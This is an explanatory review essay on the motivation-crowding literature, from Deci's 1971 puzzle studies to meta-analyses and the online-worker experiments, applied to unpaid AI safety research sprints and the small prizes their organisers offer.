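# Can small rewards crowd out intrinsic motivation among volunteer AI safety researchers?

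## What crowding out means and who volunteers for AI safety research

Many people do AI safety research without pay, at weekends or in the evenings, and organisers often offer them small rewards such as a modest payment, a prize for the best report, a certificate or a public mention. Such a reward could help, do nothing or do harm. Psychologists since the early 1970s, and later economists, have described cases of harm, which they usually explain as crowding out, meaning that the reward weakens the volunteer's own reasons for doing the work. Standard economics instead predicts that small rewards help, because they make the work more attractive.

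AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model deceives its users or building monitors that detect misbehavior. Some concerns law and policy, for example how governments could track the hardware companies use to train their most powerful models.

The quickest way for a newcomer to start is a research sprint, a short event, often a weekend, in which teams produce a research report. Participants are usually unpaid, though a few win prizes. Apart Research, which runs such sprints, counts more than 6,000 participants across 55 events. Part-time projects under a mentor take more time. In *Mentor*, a listing with a July 2025 deadline, the organisers of one three-month volunteer programme put the workload at 5 to 20 hours a week for each mentee. Newcomers can also enter open contests, in which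 an organiser publishes a question and offers a prize, and anyone may submit an entry. One route can lead to another, as when Apart Research uses its sprints to find people for mentored projects and later for fellowships. An organiser with that aim needs to know how many participants return, as well as how many reports they submit.

One organiser's account, *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, gives an idea of who turns up. Thirty-three people came, 25 of them submitted a report, and most had never done AI safety research before. Twelve stayed until five in the morning to finish. There were 216 submissions for 13 recognitions across all 17 hubs and the remote teams, so few of the Bogota participants can have counted on winning anything.

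### Two motives, and what a reward can do to them

When the Bogotá participants named the best part of the event, one mentioned working with good people on a project with impact. Another mentioned discovering an unexpectedly absorbing topic. The first answer has more to do with prosocial motivation, which means wanting to do an activity because it helps others or serves a cause. The second is close to intrinsic motivation, which means wanting to do an activity for its own sake, for instance because it is interesting. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) takes its definition of intrinsic motivation from the psychologist Edward Deci, in which the person receives "no apparent reward except the activity itself". Most volunteers presumably have some of both kinds of motivation.

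Crowding out is a fall in either motive caused by an external reward, and crowding in is a rise. The reward also encourages effort directly, which Frey and Jegen call the price effect. The net effect is the change in effort from the price effect and the crowding effect combined, so it can be positive even when crowding out occurs.

Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation*, note that different traditions call the same thing the "undermining effect", the "overjustification effect" and the "crowding-out effect". A more troublesome difference is that economists tend to speak of crowding out only when rewarding a behaviour reduces it, contrary to the price effect, according to Promberger and Marteau (2013) in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* An economist who reports no crowding out may therefore have shown only that the reward's incentive effect outweighed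 any loss of intrinsic motivation.

### A worked example

Suppose a volunteer has 10 units of motivation to work on a sprint project when nobody pays, and any payment, whatever its size, removes 3 of them. A payment that adds 1 unit then leaves 10 − 3 + 1 = 8, which is less than the original 10. A payment that adds 5 leaves 10 − 3 + 5 = 12. A payment that adds exactly 3 breaks even, and a smaller one lowers total motivation.

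If a payment adds 1 unit of motivation and removes only half a unit of intrinsic motivation, the volunteer's total motivation rises from 10 to 10.5. A small reward backfires only if it removes more motivation than it adds, so evidence that some intrinsic motivation disappears is not enough to tell whether a given reward is a mistake.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a survey of fifty experiments, give the general form. In simplified notation, and leaving out a constant, a person who receives a payment *p* has total motivation

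*p* + *B*(1 + *c* + *m* × *p*)

where *B* is the motivation the person had without pay, *c* is the effect of there being any payment at all, and *m* is the further effect of each unit of payment. The example above has *B* = 10, *c* = −0.3 and *m* = 0, which comes to 7 + *p*. If each unit of payment also eroded motivation a little, say with *m* = −0.05, the total would be 7 + 0.5*p*, and the payment would have to reach 6 before the volunteer was back at 10. If *m* were below −0.1, raising the payment would only make things worse.

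The loss is proportional to *B*, so more committed volunteers lose more. A person who starts with 20 units loses 6, while the first volunteer lost 3. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite three studies that measured people's values separately and found larger crowding out among those who had more to lose.

### More output, less motivation

In the earlier example, the payment adds 5 to the volunteer's motivation but reduces their own motivation from 10 to 7. Total motivation still rises from 10 to 12, so an organiser who counts reports concludes that the payment succeeded. If the money runs out and the volunteer's own motivation does not recover, the total falls to 7.

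Something similar happened in an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reanalyse. The 192 German students could contribute to a common pot, and in some conditions the highest contributor won a bonus, much as the best team wins a sprint prize. With no bonus, the students gave 37 units, when purely selfish players would have given 25. With a high bonus they gave 53, which is 43 percent more, but selfish players would have given 50. The excess over self-interest therefore shrank from 12 units to a statistically insignificant 3. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also estimate that a vanishingly small bonus would have lowered contributions to about 34.6. That estimate is weaker because it relies on linear extrapolation, and the low bonus used in the experiment made no significant difference.

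Psychologists have found the same problem in research on performance. *Is self-determination good for your effectiveness?* lists three findings as an "uncomfortable conclusion": incentives raise performance, intrinsic motivation raises performance, and incentives reduce intrinsic motivation. All three can be true if the incentive raises performance by more than the loss of intrinsic motivation lowers it, at least while the incentive lasts.

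Persistence therefore matters, meaning continuing or returning to the work, especially after a reward has ended. Promberger and Marteau point out that psychologists usually measure behaviour after withdrawing the reward, while economists usually measure it with the reward in place, and the two methods can give different results for the same reward. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Meier (2020), in *Incentive-Based Interventions*, describe a case in which Swiss university students decided each semester whether to give to two social funds. Students whose donations were subsidised gave more while the subsidy lasted. Once it stopped, they gave less than students who had never had one.

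Rewards can also increase an activity even after they end. Gneezy and colleagues report that students who earned money for eight gym visits in four weeks kept going to the gym after the payments stopped, though a replication found a steeper decline in attendance. In a similar experiment at a large company, only employees who had not been going before formed a habit, while the regulars returned to their old level. AI safety volunteers probably resemble the regulars, since they started volunteering before anyone paid them.

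A reward may also change who takes part, an effect called sorting, rather than how hard the same people work. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied the pay that candidates expected for a health promoter job in Uganda. According to a summary of the paper, which covered 4,863 potential applicants, higher pay attracted 36 percent more of them. It also discouraged the most prosocial, who tend to stay longer and perform better, because people took high pay as a sign that the job did less for the community.

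Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, found a better outcome in Zambia. Advertising career prospects in a new health job drew applicants who were less prosocial on average. But the additional applicants who were good enough to get the job were as prosocial as the others and more talented, and they performed better. Selection may explain why the two results differ. A programme that selects carefully can tolerate a less prosocial applicant pool, but a sprint that admits everyone would also take in the less prosocial applicants.

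### Why a reward might cost motivation

Researchers have proposed four main causes.

- The reward may feel controlling, so that people stop seeing the work as their own choice, an idea at the centre of self-determination theory in psychology.
- It may signal that the task is unpleasant or of little value, since people wonder why anyone would need to pay for it.
- It may spoil the look of generosity, because an onlooker can no longer tell a volunteer who cares from one who wants the money.
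- It may turn a favour into a trade, after which people judge the work by whether the price is fair.

Each can also have the opposite effect. Frey and Jegen expect crowding in when people see a reward as supportive, because it then strengthens their self-esteem and sense of freedom. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, give two conditions under which a reward signals that the task is dull or the person's ability is low. The person offering it must know something about the task, or about the other person's ability, that the other person does not. The offer must also be more likely when the task is dull or the ability low. The first condition could easily hold in a sprint, where organisers know the field and most participants are new to it. The second is doubtful if organisers offer the same prizes whatever the topic and whoever signs up, because such prizes carry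 little information about either.

There is little evidence on which cause matters most. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) ran an experiment to compare the bad-news account with the view that people infer from a payment what kind of activity they are engaged in. The second view explained their results better overall. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes likewise judged about half of the fifty experiments they reviewed to be consistent with a change in how people frame the situation, more than for any other mechanism. Nearly a third of the experiments showed crowding in. These proportions are weak evidence of how common either effect is in ordinary life, because the experiments were mostly games about sharing and cooperation, which give people a motive that a payment could displace.

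The effect of a reward may also depend on whether someone is already interested in the activity. Bardach and Murayama argue that a reward can get people who are not yet interested to start learning and discover that they enjoy it, but that it may interfere once their interest is established. Winkler-Schor and Brauer (2024) similarly point out that some people will not try a new activity without an incentive, and so never find out that they like it.

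### What a small reward is worth

Organisers' rewards include stipends, which are fixed payments for taking part in a programme whatever the quality of the output, and symbolic awards, such as badges or certificates, which have no cash value. A reward is contingent if it depends on taking part, finishing or doing well. Dividing the expected cash reward by the hours of work required gives an implied hourly rate, which makes cash rewards easier to compare.

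For a weekend hackathon in early 2026, Apart Research advertised $2,000 in cash prizes and expected more than 500 participants, an average of less than $4 each. If each person worked 20 hours, that came to less than 20 cents an hour. Even a participant who believed their chances were ten times the average would have expected less than $2 an hour. The cash was a token payment, far below what participants could earn elsewhere in the same time. The top teams could also present at a workshop in Paris and compete for a fellowship, and these opportunities may be worth far more than the cash to somebody hoping to enter the field.

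### Experiments, comparisons and surveys

The best way to learn whether a prize like that helps or harms is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the offer. With enough people, the two groups differ at the outset only by luck, so a clear difference in their later effort can be attributed to the reward. If the organisers announce the reward before people sign up, it can also affect who joins, and the experiment measures both effects together. Announcing it only to people who have already joined isolates the effect on effort. In Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues separated the two effects by varying only what the recruitment drive emphasised and giving everyone the same terms once in the job.

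A before-and-after comparison shows that something changed, but not why. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe how the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a fifteen-day limit in December 2001 and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Sick calls over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold. The commissioner then cancelled the firefighters' holiday bonuses, and the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Either a lost sense of duty or anger at the two decisions would explain the increase, and there was no second department under the old rules to compare with. Sprints have the same problem. The last day of the Bogotá event, a Sunday, fell on a national election, and an organiser who had introduced a prize that weekend could easily have blamed the prize for that day's low attendance.

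Surveys can record why people say they came and whether they enjoyed it, which attendance figures can't. However, only 13 of the Bogotá attendees answered the questionnaire before the event, and those who answered may well be the keenest. Even with a larger sample, a correlation between pay and enjoyment would have several possible causes. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) uses crowding theory to predict that enjoyment and monetary rewards are negatively related among programmers. The same pattern could appear without any crowding out if programmers who enjoy the work less are the ones who insist on being paid.

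## Laboratory puzzles and the pooled studies that followed

Research on crowding out largely began with three small experiments that the psychologist Edward Deci published in 1971. At the time, most psychologists expected a reward to increase whatever behaviour it followed, and the behaviour to return to its old level once the reward stopped. Deci predicted that people who already enjoyed an activity would do less of it after payment stopped than they had before it began.

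*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes Deci's experiments in detail. In the first, 24 students came to three sessions, at least a day apart, and worked on a Soma puzzle, fitting solid pieces together to match a drawing. Partway through, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked. An observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Since the students had no incentive to continue and thought they were alone, Deci treated that time as a measure of intrinsic motivation. Psychologists have relied on this free-choice measure ever since.

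The two groups differed only in the second session, when one group earned $1 for each puzzle solved. In the third session neither group was paid, and the experimenter told the formerly paid students that the budget had covered only one paid session. From the first session to the third, the time this group spent on the puzzles during the break dropped relative to the other group's. Lavorata's *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* puts the combined difference at 77.6, which in seconds is about a sixth of the break, and calls the drop significant. Ryan and colleagues call it only marginally significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large somewhat more often than the usual cutoff of 5 percent of the time. Deci was cautious too, and wrote in the abstract of *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* that motivation "tended to decrease" with money. Ryan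 and colleagues work in the tradition that Deci founded, yet they think a journal would very likely reject the paper today.

The second experiment looked more like volunteer work. Two teams of four students wrote headlines for a college newspaper. After four ordinary weeks, one team began earning 50 cents a headline, and three weeks later its members heard that the money had run out. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the formerly paid team barely improved and tended to miss more shifts. But each condition had only one team, so a quarrel or a run of exams in either team could have produced the same difference as pay. Speed is also an odd measure of enjoyment, because someone who loves writing headlines may well spend longer on them.

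In the third experiment, Deci went back to the puzzles and replaced the money with praise. Students who received no praise lost interest over the three sessions, but those who were praised did not. In a follow-up, Deci paid some students for turning up, whatever they did with the puzzles, and found that they did not lose interest either.

### A promised award and a surprise one

In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested the idea in a nursery school. They promised some children a "good player award" for drawing, gave others the same award as a surprise, and gave a third group nothing. During free play some days later, the children who had been promised the award spent less time drawing than those who had received nothing. The children who got the surprise award kept their interest. Drawing in order to get an award, rather than receiving one, therefore reduced the children's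 interest.

A later experiment made the same comparison with money. As Ryan and colleagues recount, Murayama and co-workers had people play a stopwatch game inside a brain scanner. They promised one group money for each success and surprised the other group with a comparable sum afterwards. When given free time, the group that had been promised money played less. It also showed less activity in brain regions that respond to rewards once the promised payments had ended.

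Organisers normally advertise sprint prizes in advance, so participants are like the children who drew expecting an award. An organiser could surprise people with a prize once, but regulars would soon expect the money.

### Two explanations for the loss

Deci and Richard Ryan later developed self-determination theory, which holds that people stay motivated when they can satisfy three psychological needs: autonomy (the sense that their actions are their own choice), competence (the sense that they are effective) and relatedness (the sense of connection to others). A reward reduces autonomy to the extent that it feels controlling, and it supports competence to the extent that it is informative, meaning that it tells people they are doing well. On this view, a dollar per puzzle is mostly controlling, while sincere praise is mostly informative.

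The wording and setting of a reward can change whether people notice its controlling or its informative side. Ryan, Mims and Koestner (1983), in *Relation of reward contingency and interpersonal context*, tested 96 students on puzzles under several kinds of reward and concluded that the effect depended on which side stood out. Even praise could be informative or controlling. Telling a newcomer that their experiment was well designed gives them information, but telling them that they did as well as they were supposed to puts them under pressure.

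Lepper and colleagues had a different explanation, the overjustification hypothesis. It assumes that people work out their own motives partly by looking at what they do, much as an onlooker would. A child who draws without an award concludes that drawing must be fun. An award gives the child a second, sufficient explanation for drawing, so the child may conclude that the award was the reason.

This kind of inference should matter most to people who do not yet know how much they like an activity. In Chicago Booth's *The Two Big Strategic Mistakes That Investors Make*, marketing professor Oleg Urminsky points out that most tests of the hypothesis used young children. He doubts that teenagers need such indirect evidence to tell whether a puzzle interests them. By the same reasoning, overjustification is a more plausible risk for somebody at their first sprint than for somebody who has spent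 their evenings on AI safety for two years.

Both accounts predict that a larger reward will do more damage, because it feels more controlling and offers a more convincing alternative explanation. They also predict that the damage will last, at least until something else changes how the person sees the activity. Later experiments tested both predictions.

### Pooling the experiments

By the 1990s there were enough experiments to combine in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. The best known, *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999), covers 128 studies. *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) pools 142 randomised laboratory experiments.

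Both report their results as *d*, the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the time people spend on a puzzle in their break has a standard deviation of 150 seconds, a *d* of −0.40 means that rewarded people spend 60 seconds less on average. If the times follow a bell curve, a rewarded person picked at random will still outlast a randomly picked unrewarded one about 39 percent of the time.

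| Reward | Free choice, 1999 | Free choice, 2023 | Stated interest, 1999 | Stated interest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For engaging in the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| For finishing it | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | not significant |
| For performing well | −0.28 | −0.24 | not significant | +0.11 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.26 |

Rewards for performing well did less harm than rewards for engaging or finishing. Self-determination theory would predict this, because people also learn something about their competence from performance rewards. Lehtivuori found no significant effect on free choice from unexpected rewards (−0.04) or from rewards that did not depend on doing the task (+0.10). The terms of a stipend determine which figure applies. A stipend that participants keep whatever they do resembles a reward that does not depend on the task, while one that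 requires them to log hours every week is closer to a reward for engaging.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan were partly answering Cameron and Pierce, who had pooled the experiments in 1994 and judged the loss of motivation minimal and of little consequence for schools. In 1996 Eisenberger and Cameron called the loss a myth. Deci's team replied that these authors had entered some numbers wrongly and put some studies in the wrong categories. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) repeated the criticism in the journal that had published Cameron and Pierce. Lehtivuori describes the question as still unsettled and cites a 2001 review by Cameron and co-workers that again reached very different conclusions, so Ryan and colleagues overstate the agreement when they write that nobody has significantly challenged the reanalysis by Deci's team.

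Lehtivuori's own results clearly favour Deci's side on free choice, but they are not fully independent support. The dissertation starts from the same theory as the 1999 review, follows the same steps, and presumably includes many of the same experiments.

The size of the effect is less certain than the agreement between the two reviews suggests. According to Madrian in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce examined more than 100 tests of pay for enjoyable tasks and found a typical sample of only 15 people. Even with 15 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true *d* of −0.40 less than one time in five. The experiments that do detect an effect are then mostly those in which chance exaggerated it, and if journals prefer to publish those, the pooled average is too large. Deci, Koestner and Ryan reduced this problem by tracking down unpublished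 studies, but Lehtivuori used only published ones.

None of the tests that Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed reported time spent, output and speed together. Students who solved puzzles for money may have become quicker at them, and so spent fewer minutes on the same number of puzzles. A researcher who measured only time would mistake this for a loss of motivation.

The effects on stated interest are also much smaller than the effects on behaviour. People may not notice, or may not admit, that they have lost interest. Alternatively, free choice may reflect more than interest, since people sometimes stick at a puzzle to prove something to themselves and sometimes stop because they are tired.

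The pattern is even weaker in ordinary workplaces. Lehtivuori pooled surveys of 42 employee samples and found that intrinsic motivation correlated with positive feedback and with base salary (0.19 for each). Its correlation with performance pay was not significant (0.05), but was slightly negative (−0.10) where employees felt that the pay was meant to control them.

### Quantity, quality and publication bias

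An organiser may care more about the research volunteers produce than about how much they enjoy it. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli and colleagues, 2014) combined 183 results, covering about 212,000 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not there were incentives, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. When the two were considered together, incentives were the better predictor of how much people produced, and intrinsic motivation of how good it was. Intrinsic motivation mattered less when the incentive depended directly on performance.

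If the same holds for research, paying for each report submitted would bring in more reports but might do little to improve their quality. The quality result is correlational, though. People tend to enjoy what they are good at, so skilled researchers would show both high motivation and high quality even if neither caused the other.

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, pooled 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in which economists ran experiments on whether money improves performance. The average partial correlation between incentives and performance, which measures how closely the two move together after accounting for other factors, was 0.046 on a scale from −1 to 1.

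Cala and colleagues then corrected for publication bias, the tendency of expected and statistically significant results to reach print more often than others. Without such bias, imprecise studies should miss the true value equally often in both directions. In this literature the imprecise studies leaned towards large positive effects. The simplest correction fits the line

reported effect = true effect + *b* × standard error

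where the standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is and *b* measures the bias. A perfectly precise study would have a standard error of zero, so the point where the line reaches zero gives the corrected effect. This and most of the more elaborate methods put it at about 0.02. For two groups of equal size that is roughly *d* = 0.04, a tenth of the loss in the first row of the table. One of the models implied that journals were almost three times as likely to publish a significant positive result as an insignificant one. Laboratory experiments kept a small positive effect after correction (0.07), while in field experiments the effect was close to zero.

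Some of the uncorrected averages do not fit crowding theory well. Incentives appeared to work better on appealing tasks (0.069) than on unappealing ones (0.025), even though people have more enjoyment to lose on an appealing task. Smaller rewards did slightly better than larger ones (0.056 against 0.038). However, the studies being compared also differ in other ways, such as whether they took place in a laboratory.

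These are net effects, so an average near zero could mean that crowding out cancels the motivating effect of the money, or that the money has little effect either way. Cala and colleagues also suggest that rewards may distract people from the task. Whichever explanation is right, the result gives less reason to expect much extra work from a small prize or to worry that it will do harm.

### After the reward stops

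Neither Deci's experiments nor the pooled averages show how long a loss of interest lasts. Goswami and Urminsky studied this in *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* (2017), which grew out of a dissertation by Goswami (2016). Online workers chose 30 times between a half-minute arithmetic problem and an entertaining video advertisement of the same length. The first eight choices carried no bonus. In the next ten, half of the workers could earn 5 cents per problem solved, and they knew the offer covered only that round. The last twelve again carried no bonus.

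In the first experiment, with 77 people, the bonus group chose arithmetic 88 percent of the time while the bonus lasted, against 61 percent for the other group. On the first choice after the bonus ended, 53 percent of the bonus group chose arithmetic, compared with 72 percent of the other group. But over all twelve final choices, the two groups were nearly equal, at 66 and 65 percent. Goswami also pooled ten experiments with 1,098 people. In the pooled data, the drop had effectively disappeared by the third choice. After a few more choices, the people who had earned bonuses were doing slightly more arithmetic than the others, and they also rated it slightly more interesting.

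Goswami and Urminsky think that people who have worked harder than usual simply want a rest. Three further experiments support them:

- A short, easy break after the bonus round removed the drop, but a break that involved difficult choices did not.
- Paying people to watch the videos led to no drop in watching afterwards, although they enjoyed the videos too.
- A higher payment for the arithmetic also left no drop, whereas both self-determination theory and the overjustification hypothesis predict a bigger one.

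People have good reason to rest after a sprint that ends at five in the morning. Low activity the following week would therefore be weak evidence that the prize had reduced anyone's motivation.

If the drops among Deci's students and the nursery children were real, some loss of interest outlasted any need for rest. The students had at least a day between the paid session and the last one, and the children had several days. Goswami argues that the older laboratory studies measured behaviour only immediately after the reward ended, which is true of many of them but not of these two.

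Disappointment is another possible cause, since Deci's students learned without warning that the money had run out. Madrian describes how Esteves-Sorenson and Broce tested this with people who had volunteered to taste and rate cookies. Some earned 75 cents a cookie in the first session and nothing in the second. While they were paid, they rated 62 percent more cookies than the unpaid group. After the pay stopped, they still rated slightly more and worked faster, but there were signs that their evaluations had become sloppier. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce read the sloppiness as a reaction to the unexpected loss of pay. Another group knew from the start that only the first session would be paid, and the pay did not harm their performance either. The evidence for the drop in quality is only suggestive, but it deserves attention because an organiser who counted reports would miss such a drop.

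Goswami collected 18 field studies of temporary incentives for activities such as exercising, giving up smoking and finishing a course. According to Urminsky, none of them left people doing worse after the incentive ended than people who had never had one. But Goswami left out studies of prosocial activities such as giving blood or donating to charity, which would have excluded the study of Swiss students who gave less once their donation subsidy stopped. The omitted studies are more relevant to AI safety volunteers, many of whom want to help.

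Evidence on helping is mixed. Ryan and colleagues report that in a study by Warneken and Tomasello (2008), toddlers who received a toy for picking up things an adult had dropped or could not reach later helped less than those who received praise or no response. Toddlers may not be a good guide to adults, and *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) is more relevant. It pooled experiments in which 2,894 people who use natural resources in real life made 44,540 decisions about conserving them. Payments increased conservation, and on average people did not conserve less once the payments had ended. That held both where the local users benefited and where the benefit went to others. Vorlaufer and colleagues warn that weaknesses in the experiments make it uncertain how far the result applies elsewhere.

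### From minutes to months

Deci's free period lasted eight minutes, and the last twelve choices in Goswami's experiments took about six minutes. The laboratory studies are therefore weak evidence about persistence over months, whether they find a loss or a recovery. A loss of sixty seconds in eight minutes cannot be scaled up to estimate how much less a volunteer would work over a year after a prize. The newspaper experiment ran for months, including a follow-up the next semester, but it had eight participants.

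The people and tasks also differ from those in volunteer AI safety research. Goswami's workers all received $1.75 for taking part, so even those without a bonus were doing a paid job. Puzzles and arithmetic problems offer little beyond the interest of solving them, so a student who loses interest picks up a magazine. A volunteer who tires of debugging an experiment may carry on because the results matter, a teammate is waiting, or a finished project would help with a job application. The puzzle studies could therefore exaggerate the danger.

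These studies could also understate the crowding-out effect among AI safety volunteers. A person solving a puzzle is not trying to help anybody, so payment cannot weaken a desire to help or make them look less generous. The same is mostly true of the cookie tasters. Someone who gives up weekends to reduce the risks from AI may care a great deal about helping others, so payment could reduce their motivation more.

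The ranking of rewards probably holds outside the laboratory better than the effect sizes do. Praise did better than promised payments in both large reviews, and money that did not depend on the task did no detectable harm. Employees' answers about feedback and salary loosely fit the same ranking. How people interpret a reward seems less specific to puzzles than how many seconds they spend on them, so it is reasonable to expect a similar ranking among volunteer researchers.

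## Very small payments to charity collectors and online workers

Collecting for charity resembles AI safety volunteering more than solving puzzles does. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, the economists Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) offered some school pupils a tiny share of the donations they collected. Those pupils raised less than pupils who were offered no payment. The paper appeared in a journal in 2000, and its title became a well-known rule.

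### The door-to-door collectors

Israel holds several donation days a year, when high-school students go door to door to raise money for a cause such as cancer research. The experiment involved 180 students aged about 16, who collected in pairs. An experimenter told all of them how important the collection was, and that everyone would learn how much each pair had raised. The experimenter said nothing about pay to a third of the pairs, promised another third 1 percent of what they collected, and promised the rest 10 percent.

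The unpaid pairs collected 238.67 shekels on average, the pairs paid 1 percent collected 153.67, and the pairs paid 10 percent collected 219.33. At about 3.5 shekels to the dollar, the average pair paid 1 percent split about 44 cents.

The evidence for the 36 percent drop is fairly weak. Collectors worked in pairs, so each average comes from 30 results rather than 60. Gneezy and Rustichini used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups by ranking their results. The difference between no pay and 1 percent had a p-value of 0.098, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. The p-value was 0.052 for 1 percent against 10 percent, and 0.705 for no pay against 10 percent. None of these meets the usual cutoff of 0.05, and Gneezy and Rustichini used a looser one of 0.1.

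The experimenter also made each offer to whole groups of 15 pairs, so only two groups faced each pay level. Students normally collect with their school class. If one class cared less about the cause, or had a poorer neighbourhood to cover, all 15 of its pairs would have collected less, and the test would have counted them as 15 separate pieces of evidence.

Much of the shortfall came from pairs who collected nothing. Nine of the 30 pairs on 1 percent did so, compared with three unpaid pairs and two on 10 percent. Among the pairs who collected anything, the unpaid ones averaged about 265 shekels and those on 1 percent about 220. The small payment therefore seems to have put some pairs off altogether, and perhaps also made others stop earlier. The difference might have been larger if pairs could have raised more than the 500 shekels their receipts covered. Five unpaid pairs reached that limit,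 compared with one pair on 1 percent.

### Test questions at four prices

In the other experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa spent 45 minutes on 50 questions from a university entrance test. Gneezy and Rustichini chose questions where the score would depend mostly on effort. Every student received 60 shekels, or about $17, for attending. A quarter of them were offered no further payment, and the others earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

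The students with no payment per answer got 28.4 questions right on average, compared with 23.1 for those paid 0.1 shekel, 34.7 for those paid 1 shekel and 34.1 for those paid 3 shekels. The drop from no payment to 0.1 shekel had a p-value of 0.088, and the rise from no payment to 1 shekel had a p-value of 0.069. The only firm result was that students did better for 1 or 3 shekels than for 0.1 shekel (p = 0.0004 and 0.0006), which is unsurprising.

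Here too, some people gave up. Eight of the 40 students on 0.1 shekel scored zero, compared with four of those who were not paid per answer. If the four extra students had scored 28, the group's average would have risen by almost 3 points, about half of the gap between the two groups. Gneezy and Rustichini also compared the groups after leaving out everyone who scored below 16, because nobody on the higher rates had scored that low. The averages became 33.1 without payment and 30.7 at 0.1 shekel, and the difference was no longer significant.

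They also compared only the best students in each group, to check that the difference was not due only to people who gave up. The top ten averaged 43 without payment and 40.1 at 0.1 shekel, which was not a significant difference either. An appendix reports significant differences between the top halves of the two groups and between the bottom halves, although the whole groups did not differ significantly at the usual cutoff. The test assumes random samples, so sorting people by score first makes a difference look more certain than it is. The same problem affects the comparison of the ten best charity pairs, where the unpaid pairs averaged 439 shekels and those paid 1 percent averaged 316.

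In *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, Rydval and Ortmann reanalysed the scores and found that they varied far more among students at the same pay level than between pay levels. The best student answered 32 more questions correctly than the worst at 1 shekel, and 34 more at 3 shekels. The largest difference in median score between any two pay levels was 13. They attributed most of the variation to ability. When people vary this much, groups of 40 can easily differ by a few points by chance.

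Still, the two experiments found effects in the same direction. Their p-values for the small payment combine to about 0.05 if the experiments are independent and the grouping of the charity pairs is ignored. That would be reasonable grounds for trying again, which Rustichini did with Roberta Dessí and 278 students in Toulouse. The students were given 27 reasoning puzzles from an intelligence test. Those who received €15 for attending averaged 18.04 correct answers with no payment per answer and 18.19 with a payment of 1 cent. Those who received €1 per answer and no attendance fee averaged 19.35. None of these differences was significant. Students who received 1 cent per answer and no attendance fee, and so earned about 18 cents each, also averaged 18.19.

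Dessí and Rustichini suspect that the Toulouse students did their best anyway because they found the test interesting. It was unfamiliar and let them see how they compared with their peers. Students paid €1 per answer did spend significantly longer on the questions, but this did little to improve their results. The Toulouse test may be a better guide to research than the Haifa test, because an extra hour on a hard research problem often produces nothing either.

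### Why a little could be worse than nothing

Gneezy and Rustichini favor the explanation that offering money changes how people understand the arrangement. Students who aren't offered payment per answer simply try to do well, perhaps because the attendance fee seems to call for it. Students who are offered it consider whether the payment is worth the effort, and a tenth of a shekel is too little. A higher payment restores their effort. On this account, the harm comes from offering any payment per answer, and Gneezy and Rustichini guessed that an even smaller amount would have led to worse results.

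They also partly agree that a tiny payment is insulting. A payment can be too small for what else is at stake even if the sum isn't tiny. In their example, a professor who gets an extra $200 a month in return for a smaller office may resent it more than getting nothing. By the same logic, someone who works on AI safety to prevent a catastrophe could find even $100 insultingly small.

Householders may also have given less to the paid pairs because they seemed less sincere, though this explanation applies only to the collectors. PsyPost reports that Alixandra Barasch and colleagues found that people who are paid to speak for a charity are less effective at conveying sincere concern for it. But this can't explain the pairs who came back with nothing, who probably knocked on few doors, and it doesn't explain the recovery at 10 percent.

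People who set rewards may not realize that small ones can lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer their partner gave. 46 of them chose to give their partner a tenth of that shekel as an incentive. Judging by the Haifa results, this would have lowered their partner's score and reduced their own earnings. In a similar exercise about the charity collection, 19 of 25 participants preferred a pair of collectors paid 1 percent of the donations to an unpaid pair, although they had to cover the payment themselves.

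### Ten thousand online workers

The largest test of a very small payment is *What Motivates Effort?* by DellaVigna and Pope (2016; journal version 2018). They recruited nearly 10,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs, and paid each of them $1 to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately, as fast as possible, for ten minutes. They randomly assigned each worker to one of 18 versions with different incentives, with about 550 workers in each, compared with 40 students at each pay level in Haifa.

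With a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, workers scored 33 percent more than with no bonus. A bonus of 10 cents added another 7 percent. A third version paid a tenth of a cent per 100 points, or roughly 2 cents on top of the dollar, which should have lowered scores if small payments backfire. Workers scored 24 percent more than with no bonus, about what DellaVigna and Pope's model of effort predicted from the other pay levels.

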